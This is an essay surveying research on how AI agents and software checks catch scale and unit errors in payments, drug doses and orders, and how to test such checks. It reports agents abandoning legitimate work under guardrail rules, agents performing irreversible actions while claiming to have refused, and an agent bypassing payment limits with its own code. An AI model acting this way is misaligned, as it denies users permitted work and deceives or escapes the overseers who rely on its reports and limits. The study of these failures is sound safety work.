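A hard limit blocks an action, while a soft limit gives a warning that the user can override. Many hospitals use both in infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusions in a newborn intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to give too much, or about one in every 2,300 infusions, and some of these doses were 7 to 29 times the maximum. Staff reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after a soft warning,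 but they overrode 79% of the warnings about high doses. Some overrides were probably correct, since a doctor may order an unusually high dose on purpose.

Even a hard limit may leave a way around it. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, staff who reach a hard limit must either reprogram the pump or stop using the software that enforces the limits. Similarly, an agent that can read its wallet's private key could get around a payment limit by writing its own code to send the payment, so the limit has to cover every way the agent can send money.

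Limits also miss errors that fall within them. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a study of one hospital that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The researchers estimated that pumps with limits but no connection to the prescribing system would have prevented only one of these errors.

A trading error at Citigroup shows how a soft limit can fail. According to the FCA, one of Britain's financial regulators, on 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion, a scale gap of 3.9. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells large orders in portions over the day, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

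The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that the order triggered 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, and a trader could override the other 646 without reading them all. A hard limit on an order's total value would have stopped the whole order, but the software didn't have one.

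An agent could get around a per-transaction limit by splitting a payment into parts, so LambdaClass' payment toolkit for agents also limits spending per hour and per day.

### Bithumb's missing safeguards

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a much larger error on 6 February 2026. It meant to share 620,000 won, roughly 400 dollars, among 249 winners of a promotion. Financial News (2026) reports that someone entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, so the exchange credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins. One bitcoin was worth between 80 and 100 million won, which makes the scale gap about 8.

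Reuters' *South Korean Crypto Firm Accidentally Sends US$44 Billion in Bitcoins to Users* (2026) reports that Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the coins. But customers had already sold 1,788 of them, and Bithumb later paid about $1.6 million in compensation, according to Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026).

Bithumb credited customers with about 15 times the roughly 42,000 bitcoins it held. A transfer on the blockchain would have failed, but Bithumb was only changing balances in its own records. Its chief executive told parliament that a system upgrade had left out the step in which several people approve a payout (Financial News, *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators*, 2026). He agreed that the exchange could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins by mistake. Bithumb also compared its records with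 its actual holdings only once a day, while a competitor did so every five minutes.

South Korea's Financial Services Commission then announced stricter rules in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). For promotions and similar payouts, exchanges will need software that automatically blocks any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party will also have to cross-check the entry, and larger payments will need more approvals.

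A consistency check that blocks payments differing from the plan could catch errors that a fixed limit would miss. If the plan called for 620,000 won and someone entered 6.2 million, a fixed limit might allow the payment, but a comparison with the plan would stop it.

### Testing limits on trades written by models

Kumar, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DeFiFlowBench*, tested how well limits prevent costly trades when models write the instructions. The trades take place in a pool that holds two tokens and sets its price from their balances. A large order changes the balances a lot, so the trader gets a worse price. If an order adds a fraction f to the pool's balance of the token being sold, and the pool charges a 0.3% fee, the loss compared with the starting price is:

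price impact = 1 − 0.997 ÷ (1 + 0.997f)

The researchers counted a trade as unsafe if its price impact was above 5%. This count is only indirect evidence about scale errors, because the largest trade the limit allows depends on the size of the pool and not on what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks to sell 1 ETH in a pool that holds 1,000 ETH, at a starting price of $3,000.

| ETH in the tool call | Scale gap | Dollars received | Price impact | Result with a 5% limit |
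|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,988 | 0.4% | Goes through |
| 10 | 1 | 29,615 | 1.3% | Goes through |
| 100 | 2 | 271,983 | 9.3% | Blocked |

Models often left out this limit and relied on a minimum amount to receive. That minimum doesn't prevent the loss, because the software calculates it from a quote that already includes the price impact. With a 1% tolerance, the 100 ETH trade would need to return only about $269,000, so it would go through.

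Kumar and colleagues built a program called Koan-Safe that adds missing protections to a proposed trade. They tested it on 75 requests, using two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, and a version with no language model. In each setup, the same proposals produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades with the protections turned off and none with them turned on. Adding the protections took about two millionths of a second.

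However, telling the models to make the trades safe also reduced the number of unsafe trades to zero. The prompt was less reliable when the researchers changed the requests, for example by making an order 100 times larger or asking the model to skip the safety checks. The prompted models broke the expected safety rules in 2 of 28 cases and 4 of 30, while the Koan-Safe versions broke them in at most 2 of 34. These numbers are too small to show much of a difference. Koan-Safe was more clearly better at producing complete instructions with all the required protections.

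The limits also blocked many trades. The best version of Koan-Safe completed 26 trades or limit orders and blocked 19 for excessive price impact. The study doesn't show how many users would have accepted the worse price.

Koan-Safe adds a limit only if the model hasn't set one. This is a serious weakness, because the program leaves even a 50% limit in place if the model sets it. In a separate test with 36 combinations of amounts and limits, two unsafe trades got through. Lowering any limit above 3% to 3% stopped both, though the researchers designed this fix after seeing the failures.

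A limit can also contain a scale error. In 53 outputs, models wrote limits as ambiguous numbers without units. A limit of 0.5, for example, could mean either 0.5% or 50%. When Kumar and colleagues read numbers below one as fractions instead of percentages, 17 outcomes changed and seven trades became unsafe. They recommend requiring an explicit unit.

### Refusing amounts without a unit

LambdaClass' toolkit requires an agent to write ETH amounts with a unit, such as "0.1 ETH" or "100 GWEI" (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), and rejects a number on its own. It also handles the decimals of common dollar tokens. This should prevent many conversion errors, but LambdaClass hasn't published any measurements.

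Requiring a unit doesn't prevent mistakes when the agent is confident about the wrong unit. An agent that misreads "send 100" as 100 ETH will write "100 ETH", which the toolkit accepts. Bithumb's payout also had a unit. A visible unit does at least make the mistake easier for a person or a second model to notice.

The toolkit's error messages could also lead an agent to reduce a mistaken amount instead of correcting it. In LambdaClass' example, an agent tries to send 5 ETH when only 2.5 ETH of its daily limit remains, and the message suggests reducing the amount to 2.5 ETH. If the user had asked for 0.005 ETH, an agent that followed this advice would still send 500 times the requested amount. A safer message would tell the agent to reread the request.

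Developers can also attach units to the numbers inside a program. In *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, the security company Trail of Bits gives the example of F#, a programming language that can block calculations whose units don't match. Solidity, a common language for blockchain programs, lacks this feature, so the company recommends labelling each number with its unit and decimal places. In one audit, it found code that passed a token's number of decimals to a function that expected an amount of tokens.

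Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* describes a tool that uses a model to write these labels. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists the basic units in the program, such as tokens and dollars.
2. It labels the program's variables and calculations with these units.
3. It extends the labels to other parts of the code that use the same values.
4. The plugin looks for places where the labels conflict, sorts them by severity and reports them.

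A tool like this could have caught Moonwell's missing multiplication.

In Trail of Bits' tests of its own plugin, the plugin found 93% of the known unit errors, compared with 50% for an ordinary prompt. But the errors came from the company's unpublished audits, and it didn't report a false-alarm rate, which matters because a tool that flagged every line would find 100% of the errors. The model can also write a wrong label, which might hide an error or create a false conflict.

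The plugin checks code before anyone runs it, so it can't catch an agent that enters the wrong amount into a correct program. But the same approach might work for live payments. A model would label the amount in the request and the amount in the call, and a program would compare them.

### Comparing a value with a plausible range

The clearest example of a range check for a model's own scale errors comes from physics. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that reads dark matter papers and proposes additions to a public collection of results. Papers report interaction strength in different forms, so the system has to convert each result to a standard form.

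One paper plotted the square of the strength, so the system had to take a square root. In an early version, both the model and a later program could do this. Sometimes both did, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake could throw a correct reading off by about eight orders of magnitude. For example, a plotted value of 10⁻¹⁶ should become 10⁻⁸, but it would stay at 10⁻¹⁶ if neither took the root.

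The researchers fixed this by letting only the program do conversions. The model now copies the numbers as plotted and states what they represent. The error on that paper fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%. Similarly, an agent could give a payment tool the number of tokens, and the tool could convert it to raw units.

The model still sometimes converted the numbers and then labelled them as unconverted. The program therefore checks whether the values are plausible for the quantity the model named. The interactions are very weak, so their squares are far smaller than the original values. If the model labels the values "squared" but they are too large for that, the program skips the square root.

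Three papers triggered this range check. After it fixed the conversions, the results from two were within a factor of about 1.6 of the reference values. The third was still off by 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500, because the system had also made a mistake in extracting the data.

Automatic repairs can also introduce errors. Another part of the system restores missing powers of ten, but Yuan and Ramanathan turned it off when the form of a result was uncertain, because it might "correct" a valid squared value. For payments, blocking the action and asking the user is probably safer than guessing. If a payment of 25,000 tokens is unusual, a program can't determine whether the user wanted to send 25, 2,500 or 25,000.

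The system's automatic checks rejected or downgraded results from 50 of 329 papers, but the researchers didn't measure how many of those results were correct.

They also compared this fixed system with an agent that could choose its own methods, do its own conversions and check its results against numbers quoted in the paper. Both used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agent met the standard for accuracy and completeness on 52.6% of the results they could compare, and the fixed system on 20.9%. This is evidence that a strong agent can sometimes handle conversions better than fixed rules, even when the researchers developed some of those rules on the test papers. It doesn't show that range checks are harmful, because the two systems differed in many ways.

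### Asking a second model to review the action

Unlike a fixed limit, a second model can read the user's request. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested model reviewers on 580 tasks in areas such as finance, email and customer service. Before each step that used tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran three checks, one for missing or invalid arguments, one for skipped steps and one for unnecessary calls. If any check failed, the agent received feedback and could try again up to twice. If a check still failed after that, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

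Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 tasks without the reviewers. With them, it completed 30 of those (19.9%), but the reviewers wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks it had previously completed (0.5%). The reviewers improved the scores of all six models tested, by more than safety instructions in the prompt did. They were based on Sonnet 4.5, which also helped to create the tasks and graded the results, and this may have favoured them.

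If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong and the rates stayed the same, the reviewers would wrongly block about 23 payments for every error they fixed. The rates might well be different for scale errors, since the study wasn't about them. Only about 15% of Opus 4.5's failures involved wrong or missing arguments, and Naik and colleagues don't report how many of these were scale errors.

Guardrails can prevent much more legitimate work than this. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collects 461 examples of coding agents behaving badly and turns them into 15 sets of rules. Under one, the agent should preview which files a command will change and stop if the effect is unexpectedly broad, which is similar to a scale check. The agent reads the rules as instructions and no separate program enforces them, so they aren't really outside the agent.

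Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Runs that completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
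| Runs that refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules helped overall, but the agent gave up legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs. It sometimes stopped the whole task when it should have skipped only the unsafe part. An agent paying 40 invoices should hold the one with a suspicious amount and pay the other 39.

A reviewer for payments should probably see the user's original words and the exact tool call, but not the agent's explanation, which could pass on a false belief. It should also look up the token's decimals itself.

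### Why train the agent as well?

A fixed limit doesn't depend on what the user wants. If a company lets its agent pay up to 5,000 dollars because some of its bills are that large, the limit won't stop the agent from adding a zero to a 30-dollar bill and paying 300 dollars. A maximum never catches an underpayment, and it catches a tenfold overpayment only when the correct amount is more than a tenth of the limit, which here means more than 500 dollars.

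The company could set a separate range for each supplier, but it would have to update the ranges as prices change. An agent could catch the extra zero without these ranges by comparing each payment with the request.

The best argument for fixed checks outside the agent is that they don't share its mistaken beliefs. Lobstar Wilde's transfer matched the agent's plan, but a $1,000 limit based on an outside price would have blocked it. A fixed limit is also easier to test than a trained habit, and a persuasive message can't override it.

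It seems sensible to use both software checks and the agent's own checks. Software can convert units, do arithmetic, enforce maximum amounts and compare each payment with the expected amount. South Korea's new rules similarly require exchanges to compare a payout with its plan. The agent would still need training to take the expected amount from the request rather than copy it from its own tool call.

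Training an agent alongside these safeguards could make it depend on them. If a simulator blocks every oversized payment and the agent loses no reward for trying, training does little to teach it to check. The agent might fail to check its actions when a tool has no limit, or after an upgrade removes a safeguard, as happened with Bithumb's approval step. Developers could avoid this by penalising the attempted error even when the limit stops it, and by including some training tasks with no limit.

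## How can a scale check be tested?

No published test seems to measure how often agents catch scale errors in their own actions, or how this depends on the size of the error. But researchers have planted many other kinds of fault in agents' work, and others have studied how benchmarks grade mistakes. This indirect evidence is more useful for running a good test than for predicting its results.

### Planting errors of a known size

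The tester needs a sandbox, a copy of the real software in which actions have no outside consequences and every task can restart from the same state. Suppose a clinic needs 4,000 gloves, and its ordering tool has a "quantity" field. Suppliers might sell gloves singly, in pairs, in packs of 10 or in cases of 1,000, so a tester can easily create orders that are wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 1,000. The table shows a tenfold error at each of four points, with a matched task in which the surprising number is right.

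| Where the error is | What the tester plants | How the agent could find out | Matched task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user types 40,000 gloves, but the attached order form has 4,000 | Read the form | The form also has 40,000, because the clinic is stocking a new site |
| Tool description | The description gives "quantity" in single gloves, but the tool counts packs of 10 | Get a quote, which lists the total number of gloves | The description correctly gives packs of 10, so the agent should enter only 400 |
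| Memory | The user wants "the usual", and the agent's notes have 40,000 where past orders were for 4,000 | Look up past orders | The clinic's usual order really has risen to 40,000 |
| Conversion | A calculator tool converts 4,000 gloves to 4,000 packs of 10 | Redo the division | The clinic needs 40,000 gloves, so 4,000 packs is right |

Without the matched tasks, an agent could get a perfect score by questioning every order. The tester should also plant errors that make the order too small. Orders that are wrong by a factor of 2 aren't scale errors, but including some shows how large an error has to be before the agent reacts.

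Four points, three factors and two directions make 24 kinds of error. Using 100 tasks of each kind would require 2,400 tasks, plus the matched tasks. If an agent caught 95 errors out of 100, its true detection rate would probably be between 89% and 98%. That is precise enough to show a large difference in detection rate between tenfold and thousandfold errors, but not a small one.

A program should generate the right quantity along with each task, since answer keys can contain scale errors too, as one in Intent2Tx may.

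The tester also has to run each task without a planted error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) plants a wrong argument that the tool's schema accepts, then compares the result with a clean run of the same task. One clean run isn't enough, because agents don't always do the same thing twice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks and found that two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with a single clean run, three of the study's four faults would have looked harmful, even though their effect on the final state was within the normal variation between clean runs.

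### Could the agent have known?

A planted error is a fair test only if the agent can find evidence that contradicts it. The agent also has to find that evidence before acting, which may depend on where it happens to look.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. One fault it injected made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It eventually saw the unchanged reservation in 44 of those runs, but often only after it had first used the false information. The agent had already seen the contrary evidence and went ahead anyway in only 17 of the 101 failures.

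The other 84 failures, in which the agent never looked up past orders, still matter because looking them up is part of the habit we want to teach. The tester should record whether the agent looked in each failure, because an agent that looked and still ordered ten times too many needs different training. It has to learn to compare its order with past ones.

Small details of the tool can change the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. A developer who tests an agent with a helpful tool may therefore overestimate how often it would check with a less helpful one.

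*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, points out that when agents work through a task freely, they meet the planted fault at different points and with different histories, and some never reach it. To make the comparison fair, the tester could start every agent from the same saved conversation, just before the order. Each agent would then inherit reasoning it didn't write, so it's worth running some tasks from the beginning as well.

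The tester should also keep the runs in which the agent recovers. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in successful runs and made sure that each one caused the task to fail. This suited their purpose of testing tools that diagnose failures, but in a test of scale checks, the same requirement would exclude every error that the agent caught.

### Noticing, repairing and preventing harm

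The test should report four results:

- the share of errors the agent detects, separately for each factor and each point
- the share of correct actions it questions, separately for ordinary and surprising amounts
- the share of detected errors it corrects to the right quantity
- the harm that still occurs, in dollars, doses or gloves

What an agent says about scale can differ from what it does. It might notice that 40,000 gloves is too many and order 400 without comment, or remark on the quantity and order 40,000 anyway.

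Kraishan scored several of these stages separately. Agents treated a tool's explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the tool had worked properly, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance. The wrong values were off by only 20–60%, a scale gap of at most 0.4, and agents might notice a tenfold error more often.

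Kraishan found that adding an instruction to check every result barely changed detection of wrong values, which was 60.6% without it and 59.6% with it, but tested this on only one model, with and without reasoning. Across three pairs of models, the reasoning versions noticed fewer faults than the ordinary ones and changed course more often. Both recovered about equally often, so a single success score would not have shown these differences.

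An agent can also repair an error without commenting on it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors that agents made on their own while browsing the web and using desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of them, but in 172 of those cases they gave no visible sign of recognising the error. A tester who counted only the errors an agent mentions would miss almost a quarter of the repairs.

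Agents typically recognised an error after about one step, but some then took dozens more to fix it.

### Why task success can hide scale errors

Most benchmarks count how many tasks an agent completes correctly. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that this ignores the size of the mistakes. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 payments of 25 dollars and get 990 right. In each of the remaining ten, the first agent sends 26 dollars and the second sends 25,000, so the first loses 10 dollars in total and the second loses almost 250,000. Both score 99%, and a calibration score wouldn't distinguish them either.

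*Agent-Diff* comes closer to what we need. It copies the databases behind four workplace services before and after the agent works, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has a set of expected changes, and the agent fails the task if it makes any other change. Pan and colleagues compared balances in a similar way, but *Agent-Diff* also catches changes to things the task never mentioned. Because the list contains the values, a tester could use it to calculate the scale gap of each wrong quantity.

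*Agent-Diff* doesn't report unit confusion separately. A model labelled errors in 4,032 of the runs using 31 types, one of which includes unit confusion, but the published results give only broad groups. Reasoning failures, the group that includes unit confusion, appeared in 53.6% of runs, and wrong or invented parameters appeared in 43.3%. The 224 tasks involve files, messages, calendars and project management, so they contain no payments or doses.

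Other graders are less strict about changes that nobody requested. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) inserted a mistake into correct solutions from two benchmarks and checked whether the benchmarks' own graders rejected them. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with missing work or wrong values, which is encouraging because many scale errors are wrong values.

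However, AppWorld accepted some duplicates. In one task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. If the agent sends one person the same request twice, it still passes, because the grader checks that each expected request exists but doesn't count them. Duplicates passed in 6 of the 48 tasks that Abrich examined. In most of the others, repeating the last action seems to have changed nothing.

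A scale test should add up the amounts across all of an agent's actions, because duplicate requests can make the total too large even when each request has the right amount. Ten copies, for example, would make it ten times too large. Abrich fixed AppWorld's grader by adding a rule about the number of new records. The fixed grader rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

WorkArena, which tests agents on business software, had a similar gap. Its grader, when run once after the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in a field that nobody mentioned. These gaps matter for training too, because developers use the same graders to reward agents. At least three published training methods would give the duplicate dinner request full reward.

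Graders that read text seem to be much worse at noticing wrong quantities. *When Rubrics Fail* planted errors in medical answers and scored the versions with and without them against each benchmark's list of criteria. In its opening example, a dose that is wrong by a factor of a hundred leaves the score practically unchanged. The table shows how often the grader preferred each version when the error was in the dosage.

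| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| LiveMedBench | 8.9% | 84.6% | 6.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% |

These errors include wrong timing and frequency as well as wrong amounts, and the paper doesn't sort them by size. But size may not matter much here, because a grader whose list never mentions the dose has no reason to check it. The researchers found that criteria worked best when they stated the specific fact the error changed. For a scale test, the grader should have the correct quantity and its unit, and a program should do the comparison.

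The researchers also checked each claim against search results, on 380 pairs that the criteria had scored equally. This caught roughly 78% of the planted errors of all kinds. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, although some of those may have contained real mistakes.

### Measuring before the action runs

An agent that deletes the wrong line from a document can undo the deletion and lose nothing. The errors that Duan and colleagues studied were often reversible in this way. Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in desktop and browser tasks, in a median of two steps, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, in a median of three. But if the error is a payment or an injection, it may be too late to repair it two steps later.

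A test for irreversible actions should therefore intercept each tool call and record the quantity before the call runs. If the agent submits an order for 40,000 gloves, the test counts a failure, even if the agent cancels the order on its next turn or the supplier rejects it. Checking only the final state would miss both cases.

An agent's account of its actions can also be misleading. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models hold back when they should, and found that agents sometimes carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It detects these cases by searching the record of tool calls for the action.

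The airline test had a subtler version of the same problem. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false report, 26 had stopped endorsing the report by the end. Of the 17 that saw the reservation first and relied on the report anyway, only 3 had. A tester who read only the final messages would therefore give the best marks to agents that saw the reservation too late to avoid relying on the report.

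Some checks produce a record that the tester can score directly. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes BLACKSWAN, a procedure that runs before every action that changes something. The agent predicts what the action will do, lists specific ways in which it could be wrong, and tests each one using what it has already seen or read-only tools. It acts only if the tests rule out every error it listed. For the glove order, a tester could see whether the agent suspected the quantity, looked up the right fact, and drew the right conclusion. BLACKSWAN isn't specifically about scale, so an agent could easily spend its effort checking the delivery address instead of the quantity.

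### Errors the agent makes itself

Planted errors are convenient because the tester knows their exact location and size, but an agent that finds them may still miss errors of its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error when it is inserted into their own answer. On the benchmark's measure of this blind spot, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 52.5%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average for fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models therefore seem to have been able to correct themselves but didn't.

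If the same is true of amounts, a test that presents an order with the wrong quantity as a colleague's draft will make an agent look more careful than it is. A better test would put the wrong quantity in the agent's own draft, and a still better one would use quantities that the agent got wrong unprompted.

When collecting an agent's scale errors, the tester has to record its earlier drafts, including those the agent went on to fix. If the tester keeps only the errors that reached the final tool call, the measured detection rate will be zero, because the agent missed every one of them. An agent that corrects 40 of 50 wrong drafts before submitting has caught 80% of its errors.

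The tester should report detection rates for planted and natural errors separately. Planted errors give enough cases to compare factors. Natural errors show which mistakes happen and how often, and the tester needs that frequency to work out how many alarms will be false.

### How many alarms will be false?

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 has a scale error, and a check catches 95% of errors while wrongly questioning 1% of correct actions. A million actions would include 100 errors and 999,900 correct actions. The check would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

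In general, if a share p of actions is wrong, the check catches a share d of those, and it questions a share f of correct actions, then:

share of alarms that are true = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to several checks. The last two rows use measured rates from Althoubi's verifier for shell commands, but those rates are not for scale errors.

| Check | Errors caught | Correct actions questioned | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
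|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A hundred times fewer | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Full command verifier | 95.8% | 10.0% | 96 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Its syntax and program checks only | about 50% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Reducing false alarms matters far more than improving detection from 95% to 100%, which would add only five true alarms. The parts of the verifier that Althoubi could make exact caught half the errors with no false alarms, and for many uses they would be better than the full version. The equivalent for payments would be a check that uses only facts known for certain, such as the token's decimals and the number in the request.

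A check can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. If an executed error does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless pause, stopping the 95 errors caught prevents as much harm as 95,000 needless pauses would cause, and the false alarms cause only 9,999. But this assumes that people keep reading the alarms. If they stop fewer than about 11% of the errors that the check flags, the check does more harm than good.

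One solution is to run an automatic lookup on each alarm before it reaches a person. If the lookup confirms 99% of true alarms and only 1% of false ones, people will see 94 true alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the lookup uses different information from the original check. If both would flag a year's rent paid in advance, that false alarm will still reach a person.

Most false alarms could come from unusual but correct actions. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 has a surprising but correct amount, and the check flags half of these but never flags an ordinary amount. It would still raise 500 false alarms per million actions, compared with 95 true ones. The tester therefore needs to know how common surprising amounts are in real use, and can't learn this from a test that deliberately includes many of them.

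Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many correct actions. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test of 30,000 correct actions would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms, so a smaller test can't confidently rule that rate out. Kraishan had 384 clean runs, plenty to measure a false-alarm rate of 27%. But even if none had produced a false alarm, the true rate could have been 0.7%, or about 7,000 false alarms per million actions.

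Correct actions are easy to collect. A company could run the check on tens of thousands of its past payments without sending any money, and people would have to examine only the ones it flagged. Some of those might be real errors that nobody had noticed.

### Holding out whole domains

Testing whether a trained habit transfers requires tasks unlike those in training. Holding out a random tenth of the tasks isn't enough, because benchmarks often build several tasks from one template. AppWorld's dinner task, for example, comes in three versions with different diners and shares, so an agent trained on two of them has practically seen the third.

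Holding out a whole domain would be a better test. With four domains, payments, doses, measurements and stock orders, a developer could train an agent on three and test it on the fourth, then repeat this until each has been held out. The test domain should have its own tools and units, and some of its errors should be by factors that never appeared in training, such as 12 for confusing single items with dozens. This matters because what an agent learns in one domain may not carry over to another. Kovalenko and Redchych's agents did very well on familiar office tasks but often paid without confirmation in a shop.

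The results should show scores for each domain separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on doses. They should also include the untrained agent's scores on the same tasks. If training raises detection from 60% to 90% but also raises false alarms from 1% to 30%, the agent may have learned to be suspicious of every number instead of checking them.

Tools newer than the model are especially useful for testing. *Agent-Diff* happened to include a feature of the file-storage service Box that came out after most of the models it tested had finished training. Giving the models the relevant documentation raised their scores by 19 points on tasks that used this feature, but by only about 3 on other Box tasks, probably because the models had already learned how to do those in training.

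A tester could do the same with a token created for the test, so that even an agent that has memorised the decimals of popular tokens has to look up the new token's decimals.
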